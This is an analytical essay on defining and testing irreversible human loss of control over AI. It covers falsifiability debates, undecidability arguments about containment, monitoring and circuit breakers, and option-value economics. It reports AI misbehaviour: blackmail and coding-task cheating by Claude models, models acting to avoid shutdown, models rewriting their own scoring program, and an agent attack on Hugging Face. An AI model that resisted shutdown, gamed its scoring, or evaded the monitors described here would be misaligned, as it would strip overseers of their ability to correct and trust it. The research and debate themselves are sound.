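Cotra would most like to track how many people the current AI population needs to keep it running. She guesses tens of millions, but nobody has worked it out. If the number fell to a few thousand, AI systems might need only a small group of coerced people or willing defectors. Lee doubts the number could fall that far before robots can do everything, because people are needed at specific sites all over the world, such as a particular mine in Chile.

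This number is easier to observe than influence or either kind of vulnerability. Researchers could survey mines, power stations and chip factories, and operators could run a single plant without staff for a month and count how often someone had to step in. Even so, Cotra expects an ambiguous period when a few people do scattered jobs and nobody is sure whether AI could manage without them. The number could also mislead if AI systems invented microscopic self-copying machines that bypassed robots and factories.

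A falling count would also show that people were losing the power to stop AI by refusing to work, but they might lose the will or the organisation to use that power long before the count fell.

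## The view that the concept cannot be tested at all

Some critics think no observation could establish that people had irreversibly lost control of AI, but their reasons conflict. Some of them consider the concept so vague that its supporters can reconcile it with any evidence. Others accept that it has a definite meaning but argue that checking it reliably is mathematically impossible.

### The charge that nothing could refute it

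In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that the case made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is too loose to test. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work. The book argues that training methods like today's will give AI systems preferences very different from human ones, and that once such systems are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

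A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. Barnett and colleagues agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence. They ask for a theory that also makes predictions about weaker systems, and say that Yudkowsky and Soares's book does not offer one. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its goals, because its developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that this reasoning would justify suspecting anyone. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but we assume the coworker is being generous unless we have specific evidence of a plot. Barnett and colleagues also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to predict today's fairly friendly language models, and then said that their theory had been compatible with such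 models all along.

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence. An online appendix to their book lists six kinds of bad behaviour, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and chatbots that drove users to delusion. They say this is what one would expect if AI systems had "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that such behaviour is rare and looks human rather than alien.

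This answer undercuts the critics' own charge that the theory cannot be tested. If the six cases support the opposite conclusion, as they say, then the theory makes predictions about present systems, and some of those predictions were wrong. The critics can still object to how Yudkowsky and Soares argue, because the two do not say in advance what would change their minds. Human-like drives in AI would not be very reassuring. The forum user S.K. points out in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* that aligning such systems might be no easier than preventing Germans from embracing Nazism.

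### Which early predictions could serve as tests

Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose statement *The Problem* makes several predictions that could prove wrong before any catastrophe. One is that AI should not stay long at the level of the best human scientists. As a precedent, the statement cites the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. *The Problem* also predicts that weak AI systems should show a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills. The institute would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away.

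These predictions are about how capable AI will become, and Barnett and colleagues could accept all of them. An observation can help decide between two theories only if they predict different observations. Rapid progress is therefore evidence for the institute's view over the view that AI will level off, but not over the view that AI will be powerful and manageable.

The main disagreement is over whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between "before", when an AI system is too weak to kill everyone or resist changes to its goals, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. They argue that safety methods people could test only on weaker systems would therefore have to work the first time they are used after the gap. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the gap is so sharp. They note that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but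 cannot take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar intermediate stage, in which people can notice and correct problems, as developers did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 looks like it came from that intermediate stage, since hundreds of agents took part and people still stopped them. But it fits both accounts, because it can be seen as a failure that developers will learn from or as another example of alien behaviour.

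A more informative test would take years. Developers would record how often agents break instructions when their situation suggests nobody will notice, and whether a remedy that works on one generation still works on the next, more capable one. If remedies kept failing as capability rose, the case for gradual correction would weaken. If they kept working, the book's claims about training would become less credible, though one could still object that nobody had tried the remedies on a system able to take over.

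Nobody can test that last step early. S.K. argues that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so even a hostile one would gain nothing by trying. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to the theory that AI systems will seize power once they can. If the chance that weak systems make no visible attempt is 95% under that theory and 100% under its rival, then seeing no attempts lowers the 20% only to about 19%.

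It can be reasonable to believe a prediction that we cannot check in time. Astronomers have good grounds for expecting the Sun to swell into a red giant in several billion years, because the same theory explains the older and younger stars they can observe. Barnett and colleagues accept this principle, since they require only that a prediction follow from a theory supported by evidence. But researchers have no older civilisations to observe that have already built superintelligence. They have to assemble a forecast of catastrophe from parts they can study separately, such as how training shapes an AI system's goals, and that forecast deserves much less confidence than the astronomers' forecast. This is an equally good objection to near-certainty about doom and to near-certainty that gradual correction will succeed.

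### Control as ordinary engineering

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the debate starts from a confused idea. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They doubt that intelligence can be measured on a single scale, and say that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Because people have always gained power by using tools, the fair comparison is between AI and people using AI.

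Narayanan and Kapoor break the feared sequence into two steps. Growing capability gives AI systems power, and that power leads to a loss of control. Those who fear superintelligence are mostly pessimistic about preventing the first step, so they try to make powerful systems share human aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on the first step. Engineers can audit and monitor AI systems, give each one only the access it needs, and add automatic circuit breakers like those that stock markets adopted after the "flash crash" of 2010. On this view, inspectors would test control one system at a time and would not need a separate test of whether humanity had permanently lost control.

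Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", but they do not say that it is untestable. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could help to find out whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that existing persuasion experiments prove little because the subjects risked nothing or at most a small sum, such as a £20 bonus that they could give to charity. They also expect AI to spread slowly through high-stakes work, because organisations will first want to see it perform reliably in less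 important jobs. These predictions are better tests than most in this dispute. A forecasting tournament could refute one of them within a year or two, although Narayanan and Kapoor admit that it is unclear how much allowance to make for human failings such as impatience.

Their argument is weakest where it assumes that organisations decide what AI systems can reach. Nobody gave the agents that attacked Hugging Face permission to enter it. Limits on access work only while AI systems cannot get round them, which is what people who fear superintelligence doubt. Kapoor and Narayanan have since applied the term "loss of control" to the attack, so they evidently think it can describe something observable.

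They object more strongly to putting a probability on catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. AI risk has no similar past events and no precise model, so the estimates are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* draws a similar contrast with John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish records in 1662 to show that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. Anyone with the same records could check his figure.

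This is a serious objection to giving a single probability that humanity would recover control. It applies less to narrower probabilities that drills can measure, such as the chance that operators can shut down a particular data centre within an hour.

### Whether there was any control to lose

In *Are We Losing Control?* (2021), the engineer Edward A. Lee answers that "we never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have". He thinks engineers greatly overestimate their role in designing technology. He quotes the French philosopher Alain on the fishing boats of Brittany, where builders copy the boats that come back, so the sea in effect determines the design. Similarly, software engineers introduce variations, and users and their culture determine which ones spread. Teenagers may have shaped Facebook more than its programmers did. Lee also asks who "we" are, since 7.8 billion people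 cannot collectively steer anything.

Lee is writing about the direction of technology as a whole. People may have little say in that and still be able to switch off a particular machine, just as drivers who never planned the road network can use their brakes. He also thinks that laws and education can nudge technology onto a better course. That influence is a weak form of control, and people could lose it. C(g), which measures how much an outcome depends on what people aim for, would then fall from a low value to zero. Lee's argument is another reason why any measure of lost control needs a baseline.

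### The halting-problem argument

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that whether an AI system will harm people has a true answer, but that no computer could always find it. The paper considers a safety program that inspects an AI system before it runs. The system consists of a program R and an input D, which describes the state of the world. The safety program blocks R if running it on D would harm people, so it needs a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always finishes with the right answer.

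In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Determining this is known as the halting problem. Alfonseca and colleagues show that a procedure that could always determine whether a program would harm humans could also be used to solve the halting problem, so no such procedure can exist.

1. Take any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation, so it cannot hurt anyone by itself.
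2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then, if T stops, does something that harms people.
3. HaltHarm harms people if T stops. If T runs for ever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful instruction.
4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. The answer "yes" means that T stops, and "no" means that it does not.
5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. Since that is impossible, Harm cannot exist.

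For example, T might check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is the claim that no such number exists, so T stops only if the conjecture is false. Harm would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture to determine whether this version of HaltHarm was safe.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program on any input, and conclude that no algorithm could perfectly contain it. They also use Henry Rice's 1953 proof that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. They infer that people might be unable to tell when superintelligence had arrived.

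The proof also applies to irreversible loss of control if HaltHarm does something in step 2 that permanently ends human control. The other steps stay the same. But the proof works only if there is a fact about whether human control has ended, so anyone who thinks "irreversible loss of control" is too vague for claims about it to be true or false cannot also rely on this theorem.

### Particular programs, deadlines and error rates

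The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible program, but researchers can still prove that some programs are safe. Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge made this point in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, because engineers could design a very capable system that cannot. It accepts that complex programs may still have consequences that nobody foresees.

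Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that formal verification, mathematically proving that a program meets its specification, works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They doubt that a system meant to tackle epidemics or poverty could be so restricted. Even tiny programs can be hard to analyse, and their example is the "busy beaver", the simple machine that writes the most symbols before stopping, for a given number of internal states. When they wrote, mathematicians had found it only for machines with fewer than five states. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, proved that a five-state machine that eventually stops runs for at most 47,176,870 steps, which was already the known record. There is still no method that works for every number of states, but people solved this particular case after decades of trying.

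A time limit can also replace an undecidable question with one that can be answered. There is no general way to tell whether a program will ever stop, but anyone can find out whether it stops within a million steps by running it for that long. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, therefore argue that developers should build AI systems that are certain to stop. Their preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), explains that an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of calculation on each input. If the input is L bits long, a checker could in principle try all 2^L possible inputs. For 1,000 bits, that is about 10^301 inputs, too many for anyone to ever finish checking.

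The preprint's less demanding proposal is to have a second program, the judge, examine each output and replace any it rejects with a harmless one. This safeguard can fail when a model runs in a loop, as an agent does, because the judge checks only single outputs and the loop may never end. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the whole agent to finish.

Somebody still has to write a judge that can predict what an email or a piece of code will lead to once people act on it, because preventing an irreversible loss of control would require such predictions. Several outputs that are harmless separately might also be dangerous together. Limiting how long the program runs does not make the world outside it easier to predict.

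The definition based on recovery probability already has a deadline, the time T within which people must regain control. But it also requires the regained control to be "lasting". If "lasting" means forever, the definition is still open-ended. Requiring control to last for a fixed period, such as 50 years, would avoid this.

A third way around the theorem is to tolerate some error. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that an approximate check could have an error rate as small as one likes, though never zero. They note that people run billions of programs without proof that none will start a nuclear war, and that people are confident for all practical purposes that none will. They are unsure whether the same practical safety would extend to superintelligence.

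Trials can quantify such confidence. If a system passes all of 3,000 independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 times. That may not be enough, since a system that acts 10,000 times a day could still fail up to ten times a day. The figure also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which may not hold if the system can recognise a test. Both difficulties are practical and unrelated to the halting problem.

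Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, give a newer version of the undecidability argument. They conclude that nobody can perfectly align or fully control sufficiently general AI. They propose letting many different AI agents keep one another in check, which they say would still allow "soft controllability". They ran ten debates between language models on ethical questions, with some participants assigned to argue provocatively. Across 1,029 comments, openly available models changed their stated opinions far more often than proprietary ones. The researchers regard this variety as protection against any one system becoming dominant. But the debates tested how easily models change their opinions, not whether people could correct or stop the models.

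### Yampolskiy's four kinds of control

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that people cannot be both safe and fully in control of advanced AI. He distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might respond when a passenger says "Please stop the car!"

| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
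| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps the hard shoulder |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop |
| Delegated | Does not wait for an order, and stops at a gym because it thinks the passenger needs exercise |

Yampolskiy argues against explicit control with a paradox. An AI ordered to "Disobey!" fails to do as it was told whether it obeys or not, because obeying this order means disobeying. Delegated control leaves the AI in charge. Even if the AI did what a wiser, better-informed humanity would want, he argues, it would be serving those imagined people rather than us. He sees implicit and aligned control as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control.

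The paradox proves that no agent, human chauffeurs included, can carry out every conceivable order. It does not affect orders such as "stop" or "shut down". A car that ignored only self-contradictory orders would not be fully controlled in Yampolskiy's sense, but its passengers could still stop it at any time.

Yampolskiy also draws on impossibility results from other fields, including Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's theorem that the simplest fully successful regulator of a system must be a model of that system. He argues that people cannot model a superintelligence. This is a stronger argument against being able to steer such a system than against being able to stop it. A fuse can cut off a machine without modelling what the machine does, although a superintelligence, unlike that machine, might try to avoid being stopped.

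Yampolskiy limits his claim to the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and to control with 100% certainty. He grants that a program that plays noughts and crosses is fully controllable. He demands certainty for superintelligence because he thinks partial safety is worthless when humanity's existence is at stake.

By that standard, pilots do not control aircraft and governments do not control armies. If nobody has ever controlled anything so complex, no future event could count as losing control, and Yampolskiy's position becomes close to Lee's. A usable definition has to allow some chance of failure. Yampolskiy is right that this chance should be very small when a failure would be permanent, but confirming that it is so small requires many trials. To be 95% confident that shutdown orders fail less than once in a million times, testers would need about three million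 trials without a failure.

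## Whether "irreversible" should mean impossible, too costly or too slow to undo

Even a shutdown order that worked a million times in a row would show only that people can stop a machine. They might still be unable to undo what it had done or to manage without it.

Suppose an AI system that orders medicines for a country's hospitals stops following instructions. Engineers might switch it off within an hour, but recalling the wrong medicines already on their way to wards might take days. Any deaths the medicines had already caused would be permanent. If the hospitals had dismissed their purchasing staff, rebuilding those teams might take years. Whether the incident is reversible therefore depends on whether we mean stopping the AI, stopping the harm in progress, undoing the harm already done, or restoring the skills and institutions that people have lost.

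Stix and colleagues define persistence to cover the AI's operation and the harm in progress. The harm done is a poor guide to whether people have lost control for good. To regain control, people must be able to stop or redirect the AI and have the skills and institutions to run things afterwards. Fisher (2000) gives an environmental parallel in *Reflections on Irreversibility*. Demolishing a dam does not bring back the valley, because sediment has built up behind the dam and the valley's waterlogged banks may have collapsed.

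### Four meanings of the word

When Fisher and John Krutilla argued in the 1970s that irreversibility mattered to economics, they received two contradictory replies. One was that everything is irreversible, because time does not run backwards. The other was that nothing is, because enough skill and money can undo the consequences of any decision.

Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that the claim that everything is irreversible depends on describing events very narrowly. A couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. Similarly, if people lost control of AI for ten years and then fully regained it, they could never get those ten years back. A useful definition of irreversible loss therefore has to depend on whether people can have control from now on.

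The claim that nothing is irreversible is harder to answer, because it depends on what counts as being able to undo something. "Irreversible" has at least four meanings:

- **Impossible:** nothing that anyone could do would restore control.
- **Too costly:** people could restore control, but only at a price they would not or should not pay.
- **Too slow:** control would return, but too late for the people concerned.
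- **A loss of options:** people can no longer make a choice that they may later want to make, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

The Gladstone Action Plan's definition, which Stix and colleagues collected, relies on impossibility. It describes an AI system so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* also includes cost, with the phrase "extremely costly or impossible". Sunstein suggests that cost is a continuum. People can restore some lost forests at a moderate cost and others only at a prohibitive one, and some losses cannot be undone at all.

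Whether a change is impossible to undo is a question of fact, but whether it is too costly or too slow to undo also depends on a judgement about what people should tolerate. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of irreversibility and asks whether each is purely descriptive or also evaluative. A literature review, *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, found that environmental scientists sometimes call a change "irreversible" when it is final and sometimes when it can't be reversed on a given scale of time or space. People who agree on every fact about an AI takeover could therefore still disagree about whether it was irreversible.

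### How slow is too slow

The United Nations' climate panel, the IPCC, calls a state irreversible on a given time scale if recovery through natural processes would take substantially longer than that time scale. An earlier IPCC report, quoted in The World's *The climate word of the day is ‘irreversible’* (2014), instead compared the recovery time with the time the system took to reach the state.

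These definitions can give opposite results for loss of control. Suppose AI systems seize a country's power grid in a week and people need a year to get it back. The loss is irreversible under the earlier definition, because recovery takes about 50 times as long as the loss did, but reversible under the newer one if the time scale is ten years. Now suppose a country becomes dependent on AI over 40 years and needs 30 years to recover. This loss is reversible under the earlier definition, because recovery is faster than the loss was, but irreversible under the newer one, because recovery takes longer than ten years. The newer definition is more useful to people living through the loss, because they care more about how long recovery will take than about how quickly they lost control.

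Neither definition can transfer to AI unchanged, because both count only recovery through natural processes, whereas people usually regain control by doing something.

Judging whether a change is irreversible also depends on having the right model. Fisher describes a widely used model of climate and the economy in which carbon dioxide in the air returned to its then-current level within a few hundred years. The model left out how slowly the upper ocean mixes with the deep ocean. A calculation that included this put the concentration after a thousand years at well over twice that level. Forecasts of how long a society would take to recover from AI dependence should have wide margins of error, since one missing process can make this much difference even in a field with well-measured physics.

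*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a failure to regain control by an arbitrary date does not show that the loss is permanent. If people have not regained control by 2060, observers should report only that. To call the loss irreversible, they would also need to explain why every realistic way of regaining control will remain unavailable.

### What it costs to give up an option

People who make an irreversible choice under uncertainty can lose something even before anything goes wrong, because they give up the chance to decide later with better information. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed this in 1974. Arrow and Fisher's example was a redwood forest that loggers could either clear now or leave standing until people knew more about the costs and benefits. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open "option value".

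*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the argument as a choice over two periods. The same method applies to a country deciding whether to dismiss the human operators of its electricity grid and let AI run it. The figures below are invented and show the gain or loss, in billions of dollars, compared with keeping the operators.

AI would save the country 10 in the first decade. By the second decade, the country will know from its neighbours' experience whether the system is reliable. The system is equally likely to be reliable, which would be worth 40 in that decade, or unreliable, which would cost 30. Once the country dismisses its operators, it can never replace them.

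| Choice now | First decade | Second decade, reliable AI | Second decade, unreliable AI | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over the grid | 10 | 40 | −30 | 15 |
| Wait, then decide | 0 | 40 | 0 | 20 |

Waiting is better by 5, because the country can keep its operators if the system turns out to be unreliable. An analyst who ignored what the country would learn would get the opposite answer. On average, AI control is worth 5 in the second decade (half of 40 minus half of 30), so waiting would seem to be worth only 5, against 15 for handing over now. The option value is the difference that the information makes:

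option value = E[max(A, K)] − max(E[A], E[K]) = 20 − 5 = 15

Here A is the second-decade value of AI control, K is the value of keeping the operators (0), and E means the expected value.

The same example can give "too costly" a definite meaning. Suppose the country could rebuild its team of operators after all, at a cost of c. Handing over now, and reversing the decision if the system proves unreliable, would be worth 10 + 20 − c/2. This is better than waiting only if c is less than 20, so an early handover is a mistake if reversal costs more than that. If c is more than 30, the country would rather live with an unreliable system than pay to replace it.

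The argument for waiting works only if the country learns something while it waits. If it could learn about the system only by using it, a trial on a small part of the grid would be more useful than a delay. The country must also still be able to act on what it learns. In an active loss of control, people might discover that a system was dangerous but be unable to do anything about it.

Option value does not always favour caution, because caution can also cause irreversible losses. Sunstein notes that money spent on cutting emissions is hard to recover, just as the emissions are hard to remove. A country that delays a medical AI system cannot bring back patients whom the system would have saved. Sunstein proposes comparing how likely and how large the losses are from acting and from waiting.

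People sometimes want fewer options, as in Sunstein's example of Ulysses, whose crew tied him to the mast so he could not steer towards the Sirens. A permanent treaty keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions would remove an option but could strengthen human control. A loss of options therefore counts as a loss of control only if people did not knowingly choose it, or if it leaves them unable to direct, correct or stop AI systems.

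Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, suggests checking whether an institution still has a workable alternative after it commits to a technology, which Tran calls "retained option value". The alternative has to be feasible technically, under existing contracts, and for the organisation that would use it. For example, a government that wants to leave its cloud computing provider might have to rewrite its software, transfer large datasets and retrain its staff. It could have full legal authority over a public service and still have no practical way to change supplier. Tran found that published national indicators largely do not measure whether such changes are feasible.

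Officials may also fail to use an option that is still open. Sunstein cites the judge Stephen Breyer's view that decision-makers have a deep-rooted reluctance to tear down projects once they are built. An inspector might therefore find a workable alternative to an AI system but overestimate the chance that anyone would switch to it.

### Losses that nothing can make good

Sunstein contrasts lost options with losses that nothing can compensate for. People who mourn an extinct species mean that no other good can substitute for it, not just that a replacement would be expensive. The species is still not infinitely valuable, since there is a limit to what people will give up to save one.

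Self-government may be a good of this kind. If a population lost all political influence but received a generous income from AI companies, many people would deny that the money made up for the loss. Some economists took the opposite view about nature, telling Fisher that even if nobody could restore a lost environment, people might find other things to enjoy. Fisher replied that good substitutes may not exist, and that some people value authenticity in a landscape as they do in a painting.

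Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, adds that outsiders may never know whether an attempt to restore what was lost is enough. The idea that nothing can compensate for a loss would make a poor basis for a test of irreversible loss of control. It helps explain how bad a permanent loss would be, but it does not help anyone find out whether the loss is permanent.

### Published weights and human extinction

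A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw them once other people have copied them. Deleting every copy is physically possible, but nobody knows where they all are, so publication is irreversible in practice.

Publishing a model's weights does not by itself mean that people have lost control of AI. Users can still switch off their own copies, and a weak model may do little harm even if some of them refuse. But publication may reduce the chance of recovering control later, because if the model turned out to be dangerous, people might have to stop it in thousands of places instead of one. A definition based only on whether a step is irreversible would treat every publication of weights as an emergency, even when the model is harmless.

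Human extinction is the clearest case of irreversible loss. The probability of recovery is zero for any deadline and any budget, because nobody is left to act. "Too costly" and "too slow" describe extinction less well, since nobody remains to pay or to wait. Even "impossible" may not be strictly true, because machines that outlived humanity could conceivably raise new humans from frozen embryos. The people who had died would still be dead, however, and human life would have resumed only because the machines allowed it.

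*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses "irreversibility" for the probability that a catastrophe, if it happens, ends in permanent loss. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and its irreversibility is 0.2, the chance of permanent loss from that catastrophe is 2%. The paper warns that this figure is only a forecast. Even a very high value would not show that a permanent loss had already happened.

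### Control that an AI could hand back

Suppose AI systems run a country and ignore its citizens' orders, but would hand back control if they thought it best. If there is a 90% chance that they would agree when asked, the recovery probability is at least 0.9, because asking is one of the things people can do, and the loss looks easy to reverse. But reachability analysis treats the AI systems as perfect opponents, so the same loss looks irreversible if people could not regain control against the systems' will.

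Philosophers in the republican tradition have a reason to side with the pessimistic answer. They define freedom as the absence of domination, and domination as being subject to someone else's arbitrary power, whether or not that person uses it. *Digital Domination* (2025) gives the example of a slave whose kindly master never interferes but could do so at any moment. On this view, the slave is not free. The philosopher Philip Pettit says that freedom requires open doors and no doorkeeper who could close them with little or no effort or penalty.

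*The Veto Variable* (2026) applies this idea to people's power to override AI. It borrows Pettit's distinction between people who escape interference because the powerful happen to like them and people who are more or less invulnerable to it. People who could regain control only with an AI's consent would depend on the AI happening to like them.

Some philosophers instead define freedom as the absence of actual interference. They could treat a 10% chance that the AI will refuse like any other 10% risk. This is a reasonable way to forecast whether people will get control back, but it does not show that they have the power to take it back. The 90% figure would also be hard to check, since an AI that meant to refuse could still promise to agree.

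One could also object that people always depend on somebody's consent. An elected government, for example, can take office only if the army allows it. But soldiers need pay and supplies, so they could lose a great deal by staging a coup, whereas Pettit's doorkeeper loses almost nothing by closing the door. An AI that needed people to run its power stations would also lose something by refusing consent, which would give people a way to bargain that they would not have with a self-sufficient AI.

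A harder problem is that any sufficiently capable AI might be said to obey only by consent. If control that depends on consent never counts, people would lose control as soon as an AI became able to refuse successfully, even if it went on following every order. This would erase the difference between losing control and Carlsmith's global vulnerability, in which people may keep their power only because AI systems choose not to take it. One can keep the two apart by asking whether AI systems follow people's orders now and, separately, whether people could regain control without the systems' consent if the systems stopped obeying. If people could not, they are vulnerable but still in control as long as the systems obey. Once the systems stop obeying, people have lost control and can regain it only if the systems consent.

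Recovery that depends on the AI's consent should not count as reversibility, because most people who warn of irreversible loss are worried about AI systems that resist. But it would still be useful to publish the probability of recovery both with and without the AI's agreement. If these were 90% and 2%, for example, readers would understand the situation better from both figures than from either alone.

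*The Veto Variable* notes that the argument from domination might also apply to human power over AI. If an AI were capable of being dominated, a human veto usable at any time and for any reason would be domination too. This bears on whether people should have such power over AI, but not on whether they could regain it.

### What each view means by "irreversible"

| View | What people would be unable to restore | Main meaning |
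|---|---|---|
| Stix and colleagues | The power to interrupt the AI and the harm in progress | Impossible in the strict grade |
| Gruetzemacher | Control of the AI systems | Too costly, or impossible |
| Viability theory | A state from which people can stay in control | Impossible with the permitted actions |
| Park and colleagues | Human skill | Too slow |
| Kulveit and colleagues | People's influence over institutions | Too costly, because people lose their means of recovery |
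| *Reframing AI Loss of Control* | The ability to pursue the highest goals | A loss of options |
| Kokotajlo | The ability to reduce the risk from AI | A loss of options for one group |

The sceptics' objection that nobody could observe an irreversible loss is strongest when "irreversible" means impossible ever to undo. It is weaker against a claim that covers only the next 20 years, because people could check that claim by waiting.

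People who hold these views could agree on whether a loss of control is irreversible only if they first stated a time limit, a cost limit and the group of people for whom they were judging it. Suppose AI systems command a country's army, and its citizens could regain command in 30 years by spending 5% of national income each year. The loss is almost certainly permanent for a citizen aged 75, too costly to reverse for a government that can spend only 2%, and reversible for the nation over the next century.

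A complete claim might be that the country's present adults have less than a 5% chance of regaining command against the AI's wishes within 20 years while spending at most 5% of national income a year.

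## Whether a point of no return can be recognised before it is passed

A claim about whether people could regain control over AI is most useful while their chance of doing so is still well above 5%, because they can then act to keep it there. To do that they need a warning, which might come from tests for abilities and tendencies that would make an AI model hard to control, or from signs that institutions using AI are becoming worse at managing without it.

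A warning sign also has to appear early enough for people to respond. If engineers take 60 days to notice a dangerous trend and a government takes another 90 to respond, the sign has to appear at least 150 days before the point of no return. Even an accurate sign would come too late if it appeared only 100 days ahead.

### Nineteen studies of eight properties

In October 2026, Risto Uuk and colleagues published *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, the first structured review of the evidence from model tests. They collected arguments for how people might lose control of an AI system that seeks power, and identified eight properties on which those arguments rely. They then examined 19 studies from 2024 and 2025 that each tested for at least one of these properties. Some studies tested for several, so the review covered 25 study-property pairs.

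Three reviewers scored each pair on three kinds of validity.

- Construct validity is whether a test measures the property it claims to measure. A model that recognises questions from a public test may have seen them in training, so the test may measure memory rather than awareness.
- Content validity is whether a test covers the whole property. A system that can copy itself to another computer may still be unable to pay for that computer or avoid detection there.
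- External validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment. An AI system that persuades volunteers in a controlled debate might not persuade a bank manager to transfer money.

Each score was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority view prevailed. A study with any insufficient score counted as speculative, whatever it had found. A study with at least two reasonable scores made the property highly plausible or, if it found evidence against it, highly implausible. All other studies made it weakly plausible or weakly implausible.

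A property got a "highly" verdict if at least one study had evidence at that level and no study had even weak evidence in the opposite direction. It got a "weakly" verdict if the best evidence was weak and most of it pointed one way. If the evidence was evenly split, or all of it was speculative, the verdict was "speculative". Uuk and colleagues also worked out how the verdicts would change with stricter or more lenient reviewers.

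| Property | What it means | Studies for / against | Verdict | Stricter to more lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and acting independently | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Learning a goal that fits the training tasks but is wrong elsewhere | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
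| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in how its work is scored | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and what situation it is in | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
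| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs to achieve a goal | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

The experiments often produced striking behaviour whose cause is uncertain. Lynch and colleagues put 16 leading models in invented crises and found that they would act to avoid shutdown. But in these scenarios a model could achieve its goal only through harmful action, so the models may have been solving a puzzle rather than protecting themselves. Denison and colleagues trained models on tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on. Some models then rewrote the program that scored them, without being trained to. This happened in fewer than 1% of trials, but retraining did not eliminate it.

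Pan and colleagues reported that AI systems could copy themselves. Black and colleagues tested the separate skills that replication requires and found that models fell short. Neither study showed a system that could keep itself running while it found computing power and evaded detection.

The review's overall verdict on loss of control is "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. A doctor with one blurred scan has weak evidence of a tumour, whether the patient's chance of having one is 2% or 60%, and better scans could raise or lower the doctor's estimate.

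The scores involved a lot of judgement. All three reviewers agreed on 45 of the 75 scores, and nearly all their disagreements were between neighbouring grades. Uuk and colleagues also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured dramatic results. Even so, the evidence for every property was weak or speculative.

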